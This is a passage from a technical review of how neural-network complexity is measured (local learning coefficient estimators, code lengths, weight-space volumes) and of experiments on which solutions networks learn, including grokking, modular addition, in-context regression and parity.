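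The estimator subtracts the loss at w\*, which makes sense if w\* is a local minimum, but a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't one. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates the effect of a loss with constant gradient g and no curvature. The samples drift downhill, which makes the estimate negative, at −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. With the Pythia settings, a gradient of length one would shift the estimate by only −3, but weaker localization can make the shift much larger.

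Imai's alternative uses the variance of the loss across sampled networks instead of its mean, so it needs no baseline. But each loss is computed on a small batch of data, and the randomness of the batch adds to the variance. To correct for this, Cai evaluates each sampled network on several batches, measures how much the loss varies between batches for the same weights, and subtracts that contribution from the variance.

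The correction changed the direction of the trend in five small networks trained on MNIST digits. Batch noise made up 77.5% of the raw variance at epoch 40 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). From epoch 40 to 100, the raw variance fell in all five networks, while the corrected estimate reached a low point in mid-training and then rose. This difference shows that batch noise can distort the shape of a training curve as well as its height. The corrected estimate still depends on the localization and on the slope of the loss.

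### Code lengths from prediction and from noisy weights

Older measures of description length avoid local sampling. A prequential code encodes each block of labels with a network trained on the earlier blocks. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier used this code to encode the labels of the MNIST training images in 4,100 bits, about 2% of the uncompressed length. The network they used classified 99.5% of test images correctly.

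*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) explains how to estimate the description length of the final model from such a code. The length of the whole code is the area under the curve of loss on each new example against the number of examples already seen. The part of that area above the final loss is the estimate for the model. Exact calculation would require training a new network for every example, so researchers retrain only at the start of each block. The argument was informal until Yang and colleagues proved their bound. The description length in that bound is relative to the distribution of weights that the training algorithm produces, so it is not the length of a file or a program.

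The area under the learning curve can also be roughly related to λ, because a Bayesian learner's total excess loss is about λ log n. Blier and Ollivier's code length of 4,100 bits is 2,840 nats, and dividing by log 60,000 gives about 260. Ignoring constants, this is an upper limit on λ, because the code length includes irreducible error. The earlier learning-capacity estimate for a different MNIST network was 231 ± 204. Both figures come from learning curves, so their agreement doesn't validate SGLD estimates.

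A variational code instead uses noisy weights and the bits-back scheme of Hinton and van Camp. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) uses such codes for small classifiers that extract information from a larger network, and measures a classifier's complexity by the divergence from the prior. Any variational inference method gives such a code, but a poor approximation makes the code longer than necessary. Blier and Ollivier's variational code for MNIST was six times as long as their prequential one. This gap between the two methods is larger than many of the differences between networks that one might want to measure.

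### Complexity during grokking

A network that groks fits its training data early, predicts new data no better than chance for a long time, and then abruptly improves. Grokking offers a better test than ordinary pretraining because the network's complexity should fall as training continues.

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 113, using 20% or 30% of the possible equations. To measure complexity, they searched for the most compressible version of the weights whose loss stayed within one nat of the original. They rounded the weights, replaced matrices with low-rank approximations where this helped, and compressed the result with bzip2.

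The compressed size rose while the networks memorised the training equations and fell as they began to generalise. Networks trained without regularization (a penalty or added noise that discourages complicated weights) tended to keep a high compressed size and never generalise. Because the compressed size both rises and falls, it can't just be a stand-in for training time. One of the regularizers penalises high-rank matrices directly, which makes low-rank compression work better almost by design, but networks trained with ordinary weight decay also grokked.

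The result depends on a good compressor. Running bzip2 on the unmodified weights gave a nearly flat curve, because the file was mostly random detail left over from initialization and training. Rounding alone did not show the rise and fall in the addition and subtraction networks trained with weight decay. Urdshals and colleagues' main experiments also rely on rounding, so they could miss a simplification of this kind in a language model.

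Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, report a similar fall in a 48-layer transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 97. They sorted the weights of each layer into four equal groups by value and cut the resulting grid into 4 × 4 blocks. They then scored each block's complexity using a table of how often small Turing machines produce its pattern. The total score stayed high from step 100 to step 1,000, while the network memorised, then dropped sharply by step 10,000. By the end of training, skipping the attention heads in layers 16 to 31 barely affected accuracy.

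The score has a closer formal connection to short programs than the LLC does, but a weaker connection to what the network computes. Reordering the hidden units can change the score without changing the function, because it changes which weights share a block. The procedure also doesn't check whether sorting the weights into four groups preserves the loss. A fall in the score shows that the weights have become more regular, but not that the network's algorithm has a shorter program. Zhang and colleagues study the learning coefficient in a separate, simpler learning machine, so they don't compare the two measures on the transformer.

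### The learning coefficient of modular addition

A 2023 hackathon project, *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, estimated the LLC in one-hidden-layer networks that generalise and in ones that can only memorise. Some networks learned addition modulo a number p. Others learned a random table that, like addition, gives the same result when the two inputs are swapped, but has no other rule to discover.

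In the networks that learned addition, the estimate grew in proportion to p and was about twice the value the team calculated for the simplest solution. In the networks that memorised, it grew roughly with p² and matched the number of memorised examples up to a constant. The quadratic pattern was clearest for p between 5 and 25, and larger tables were hard to fit. The two series overlap only near p = 23 to 25, where the memorising networks had the higher LLC.

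Differences in training time can't explain this result, as they might the Pythia correlation, because the networks have the same architecture and are all fully trained. The LLC estimates also depended little on how many redundant circuits a network had. Networks usually solve the addition task with several such circuits, each of which represents the numbers as points on a circle. For the largest prime, the number of circuits varied from four to seven between runs, while the LLC stayed within about 10%.

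The LLC is lower for the rule than for the table, as program length would be, but it grows faster with p. A program for addition modulo p needs only the number p and a fixed set of instructions, so doubling p adds about one bit. Doubling p doubles the LLC, because the network has to fit separate weights for each input and output symbol. The LLC here behaves like the size of an implementation within this architecture.

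The team also estimated the LLC during training. The estimate tracked the test loss during the shift from memorising to generalising, even though the team calculated it using only training data. These checkpoints were not minima, so the team restricted the sampler to directions perpendicular to the gradient, which removed the slope that Cai analyses.

### Volumes of trained networks

Scherlis and Belrose tracked their volume estimate for Pythia 31M during training. The volume fell throughout, quickly at first and then smoothly. The description length it implies therefore rose, as did the LLC and critical n_q in most of the Pythia models.

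Their comparison of two image networks controls for training time. Both had 3.4 million parameters and learned to classify CIFAR-10 images, but one was "poisoned": its training objective also rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. Both networks fitted the ordinary training data, but the poisoned one generalised worse and finished with a smaller volume. It had the larger volume for much of training, until around step 30,000, when the two networks' losses on new images diverged sharply. The difference in volume showed up even on clean training images, where the two networks behave alike. This result supports the idea that solutions that generalise badly occupy less of parameter space, though it comes from one deliberately damaged network.

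Scherlis and Belrose also varied the tolerance. For Pythia 31M, the volume shrank as the tolerance raised to the power d/2, as it would in a regular model. That exponent is about 15 million, but the LLC estimates for the Pythia models are in the hundreds. Scherlis and Belrose require similar predictions rather than a similar loss and weight the volume by a Gaussian prior, and they suggest that one of these choices explains the gap.

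Their method may produce the exponent d/2 even when the true volume scales differently. It picks random directions from the trained weights, finds the distance r at which the change in predictions reaches a threshold ε, and averages r^d. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 parameters matter, each with a quadratic effect. Almost every random direction has some component along those ten, so r is proportional to √ε and r^d to ε^500. The true volume, with the other 990 parameters limited only by the prior, is proportional to ε^5. The directions that would reveal the difference are too rare to appear in a sample of a hundred or a thousand. The method uses information from the optimiser to adjust its choice of directions, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

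So the exponent of 15 million is not good evidence that the network lacks degeneracy, and an LLC of a few hundred is not a reliable measure of how much it has. Scherlis and Belrose propose running SGLD at a series of temperatures and combining the results into a volume estimate. This would be much slower and would work only if the sampler reached equilibrium at each temperature.

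## Training experiments: which of several solutions a network learns

We can't tell from a trained network's weights which other solutions it could have learned instead, so experimenters design data that a network can fit with either a simple solution or a more accurate but more complicated one. They then vary the data and see which solution the network learns.

### When a complicated solution pays for itself

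Two-part coding makes a definite prediction about such a contest. Suppose the complicated solution takes C more bits to describe than the simple one but saves s bits on every example. Its total message is the shorter one once

n > C/s.

For example, suppose the background of a picture predicts a yes-or-no label correctly 75% of the time, and an object's shape predicts it perfectly but takes 1,000 more bits to describe. A sender who knows the background needs 0.81 bits per label. Using the shape saves all of these bits and makes the total message shorter after about 1,230 examples. If the background is right 95% of the time, the shape saves only 0.29 bits per label, and the message becomes shorter only after about 3,500 examples.

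In the free energy formula, the extra penalty for the complicated solution grows like log n times the difference in learning coefficients, so the switch comes somewhat later than it would with a fixed penalty. Both versions predict that the simple solution comes first and the accurate one later.

### Digits, colours and watermarks

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* tests the fixed-cost version by training a network to classify whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. The images contain up to three clues. The first is the digit's shape. The second is its colour, red or green, which correlates with the label in opposite directions in two groups of images. The third is a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels copied from a list of watermarks for the image's group. A network that memorises the lists can identify the group from the watermark and then predict the label from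 the colour.

One experiment has no informative watermarks. Colour alone predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, and shape always does. In another, the two groups are equally common, so colour alone does not help predict the label. The experimenters also flip 15% of the labels, which limits shape to 85% accuracy. Colour and watermark together give the label exactly, but using them requires memorising 100 patterns.

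The team found the code length of a clue by training fresh networks on growing amounts of data, with all the other clues shuffled, and applying the prequential estimate to the learning curve. A clue therefore counts as simple if a network can learn it from few examples. The team also included partly learned versions of each solution as candidates, because a network can recognise rough shapes before it learns fine details.

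They then trained networks on the unshuffled data. To see which clue a network relied on, they shuffled one clue at a time in the test images and measured how much accuracy fell. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976. Networks stopped relying on colour at smaller amounts of data when it was less reliable, and they kept using shape up to larger amounts when there were more watermarks to memorise. In the watermark experiment, networks relied most on the digit's shape at an intermediate amount of data, and less when given more. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the real changeovers were gradual because a network can use two clues at once.

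The match is impressive, but the code lengths come from the learning curves of the same kind of network. The experiment shows that how quickly a network learns each clue alone predicts which clue it uses when given them together. It doesn't test whether program length predicts this choice, because a clue with a short program gets a long code if networks learn it slowly.

### From a general method to memorised rules

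In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use the local learning coefficient (LLC) to compare two solutions. Each training sequence contains 16 noisy examples of one linear rule with eight coefficients. A transformer has to predict each output from the examples before it. The rules come from a fixed list of M rules, and the group varied M from 1 to 32,768.

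There are two good ways to do this. Ridge regression fits a new rule to the examples seen so far and works for any rule. The other, specialised method averages the M memorised rules, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. It has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution but does badly on rules it has not memorised.

The group trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps. With up to 128 rules, the networks ended close to the specialised method, and with 362 or more they ended close to ridge regression. With 16 to 128 rules, they first moved toward ridge regression and then away from it. Their loss on new rules fell until about step 2,600 for 16 rules and step 14,700 for 128 rules, and then rose.

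Carroll and colleagues explain the detour as a trade-off between loss and LLC that changes with the amount of data. If the specialised solution has a lower loss but a higher LLC, Bayesian learning favours ridge regression at first and the specialised solution once there is enough data. Their measurements mostly fit this explanation. As M grew, the difference in loss between the two methods shrank, and the estimated LLC of the specialised networks rose, overtaking that of the ridge networks near the values of M where the detour first appeared.

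The comparison is incomplete because the researchers could estimate the LLC of each solution only in networks that ended training at that solution, so they have no estimate for the specialised solution above 128 rules. That estimate also stopped rising once there were more than 32 rules, which may mean that those networks only partly implement the specialised method. Some sampling runs for small M had not settled, and the estimator also has more general problems.

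In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) state the underlying hypothesis that, at each training step, SGD favours the solutions that the posterior would favour at some sample size, and that this sample size grows as training continues. If so, a network could spend part of its training on a simple solution that its designers did not intend, even when the data specify the intended one perfectly. They acknowledge that SGD doesn't necessarily find the parameters that the posterior favours.

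The runs with many rules are a problem for this hypothesis. A Bayesian learner should always specialise eventually, but networks trained on 362 or more rules never did. Lack of data probably doesn't explain this. Training used about 150 million sequences, and with that many, a solution whose λ is higher by 1,000 needs to reduce the loss by only about 0.0001 nats per sequence for a Bayesian learner to favour it. The actual reduction is far larger, because a predictor specialised to the 362 rules can usually identify the right one after three or four examples, whereas ridge regression needs about eight.

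362 rules contain only 2,896 numbers, so storage is not an obvious obstacle. The network may still be unable to compare all the rules accurately, and smaller networks did stop specialising at slightly lower values of M. Carroll and colleagues don't reach a firm conclusion, but they also suggest that networks may lose the ability to change partway through training, or that SGD may differ from Bayesian learning here.

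### From squares to pentagons

In a smaller model, researchers can calculate λ exactly and sample from the posterior. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct them. Only one input is active at a time. The network represents inputs as directions in the plane, which in the main solutions point to the corners of a regular polygon. The pentagon solution represents five inputs and omits the sixth.

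| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon that outputs a constant for the sixth input | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The plain pentagon leaves two weights and a bias free, so its λ is lower than the hexagon's by 3/2. The posterior should switch from the pentagon to the hexagon when the saving in loss equals the extra complexity:

0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.75.

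The last term comes from the Gaussian prior, which penalises the hexagon's larger weights. The solution is n = 601, and in the group's posterior samples the switch came between 600 and 700 examples. (This calculation uses the full squared error as the loss. The noise model that the paper states would halve the loss and move the switch to about 1,300, so the match requires the sampler to have used the full squared error as well.)

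Chen and colleagues then trained the same model with SGD on 1,000 examples. They started some runs near a high-loss square and others at samples from the posterior for 100 examples. Training moved through several kinds of square and sometimes reached the pentagon, from which it sometimes moved to the pentagon with a constant output. Every move lowered the loss and raised the estimated LLC.

They propose that for each transition seen in training, the Bayesian posterior makes the same switch at some sample size. Their calculations support this for six of the eight transitions they saw and are inconclusive for the other two, which would occur at very small sample sizes.

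The converse does not hold. At 1,000 examples, the formula favours the hexagon over the pentagon by about 1,700 to 1, but no run moved from the pentagon to the hexagon. The formula also favours the plain pentagon over the one with a constant output by about 30 to 1, yet training moved from the plain pentagon to the one with a constant output. That move changes only the weights and bias of the ignored input, whereas reaching the hexagon requires the other five directions to move as well. The ease of the move seems to have mattered more than the posterior odds. Chen and colleagues note that SGD might still reach the hexagon, but with a low probability at each update.

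### Parity

Parity is a much clearer example of how a short program can be hard to find by search. The label records whether an odd number of inputs in a hidden subset are on, and the learner has to find the subset. Each noiseless example gives one linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination solves the problem quickly. Dmitry Vaintrob points out in *the subset parity learning problem* that a student could even set a network's weights by hand to carry out this method. The subset has to be secret or random, because otherwise an engineer could initialize the network with the solution.

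Gradient descent has trouble learning a parity because a guess that is wrong about even one member of the subset is no more accurate than chance. This is because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. The squares of a function's correlations with all the parities add up to at most one, so when there are many candidates, its typical correlation with the right one is small. If the subset contains nine of 18 bits, there are 48,620 candidates, and the typical correlation is at most 0.0045. For 20 of 40 bits, it is at most 0.000003. The useful signal in each component of the gradient is similarly small relative to that component's size, and it is soon lost in the noise from random batches.

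Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained transformers and ordinary feedforward networks on parities of half the inputs. The table gives the transformer's accuracy with 18 inputs. Every run in the fixed budget has 10,000 steps, while the number of steps in the scaled budget grows in proportion to the amount of data.

| Training examples | Fixed: training | Fixed: test | Scaled: training | Scaled: test |
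|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

A program for this function needs about 16 bits to name the subset, plus a fixed part that computes a parity. It saves one bit per label. Even if the fixed part takes 200 bits, by the rule C/s the bits saved equal the program's length after 216 examples. The transformer needed 80,000 examples and 100,000 steps to learn the function perfectly.

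Under the fixed budget, the transformer did best with 8,000 examples. With 2,400 it fitted the training set but did little better than chance on new inputs, and with 80,000 it learned too slowly to fit the training set. The feedforward network kept improving with more data, reliably learning parities of up to 16 inputs from 8,000 examples and up to 22 inputs from 80,000.

Part of the result supports a simplicity bias. When training does reach the parity function, it can do so even though memorising the examples would fit the training data equally well. With 16 input bits, both architectures learned the function perfectly from 8,000 of the 65,536 possible inputs.

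Paren also tested parities with random errors in the labels. Transformers did better than feedforward networks with the errors, but worse with larger parities. In another test, the data contained five small parities that each matched the label 60% of the time and one larger parity that always matched it. The transformer often did worse when trained on a new batch of examples at every step than on a fixed set of 8,000, and with new batches it never learned the reliable parity when that parity was large.

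Paren attributes these failures to a simplicity bias so strong that the transformer struggles to learn anything when no simple feature predicts well. But the results mostly measure how fast each model trains, and failing to fit the data is different from learning a simple solution that fits. The transformer also had about 35 times as many parameters as the feedforward network, a lower learning rate and more regularization, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

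### A trap for simple learners

In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) isolate the bias more carefully by adding noise to the inputs instead of the labels. They compute each label from a clean string of bits, flip some of the bits at random, and train a network on the noisy string. They then test whether the network has learned the original function. They measure complexity by sensitivity, the average number of bits in an input that would each change the output if flipped.

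Noise often makes the best prediction rule simpler than the true function. Suppose the true output is 1 when at least two of four relevant bits are on, and noise flips each bit with probability 32%. If exactly one noisy bit is on, the true output is 1 with probability 54%. The best rule therefore outputs 1 unless all four noisy bits are off. But for parity, and for the majority of an odd number of bits, the best rule is the true function.

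Transformers did well in those special cases. In 300 runs on majorities of five bits, the median transformer beat the best LSTM, an older kind of network that reads its input one step at a time. On 3,200 random functions of five to eight bits, transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs but usually failed to learn the true function. The true function had a higher error on the noisy training data than the simpler rule, so simplicity bias need not be the reason for this failure.

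Peters and colleagues therefore built a function that has almost the same error on noisy inputs as the best rule but is much more sensitive. Transformers still converged to the simpler rule. When the group added a loss term that rewarded sensitivity, transformers learned the true function, though only if the term had about the right strength. This is good evidence that a preference for low sensitivity caused the transformers' failure. The LSTMs also failed, but by memorising the training data.

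The added term usually did not help with the four-bit example above, where the simpler rule predicts much better. A short program also doesn't imply low sensitivity, since parity has a short program but the highest possible sensitivity for the bits it uses.

### Local steps and large volumes

Vaintrob and Kaarel Hänni argue that the volume of solutions alone doesn't explain deep learning. They think training favors the most efficient solution that the network can reach by small changes from what it has already learned. A solution with a large volume can be unreachable if no sequence of improvements leads to it from a typical starting point.

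Their main example is parity. According to *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, which presents their joint work, Bayesian learning with neural networks needs little data to learn any function that a small circuit computes, given certain scalings of the prior and other caveats. This includes the parity of 1,000 inputs, because a circuit of about 2,000 gates can compute it, but gradient descent can't find a hidden parity of that size. The scaling of the prior matters because only a tiny share of the weight settings in Mingard's networks computed parity.

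The experiments support the objection to different degrees. In the digit experiment, networks could learn every clue from scratch, and the order closely followed the code lengths. The seven-input networks that roughly matched a sampled prior were also easy cases. In the polygon model, training followed the posterior's general direction but missed the solution the posterior favoured most. With large parities, the short code gave almost no indication of whether training would succeed.

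Lucius Bushnaq, whose account of deep learning as approximate Solomonoff induction prompted the objection, agreed that what SGD can find matters a great deal and called the volume argument a simplified first explanation. Bushnaq added that a search that takes local steps need not stay local over long periods, because what a learner already knows affects which problem it works on next, and simple steps can eventually lead to methods that look nothing like local search.

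A variant of parity shows how this could work. If the network must also output the parities of pairs of inputs, then of groups of four, and so on, gradient descent can make progress at every stage. Vaintrob reports that ordinary training succeeds on this version. In experiments with 16 inputs, the network first learned the parities of four and eight inputs in its early layers and then combined them. The experimenter supplied these intermediate targets, whereas Bushnaq's reply depends on natural data supplying similar steps. None of these experiments measures how often it does.
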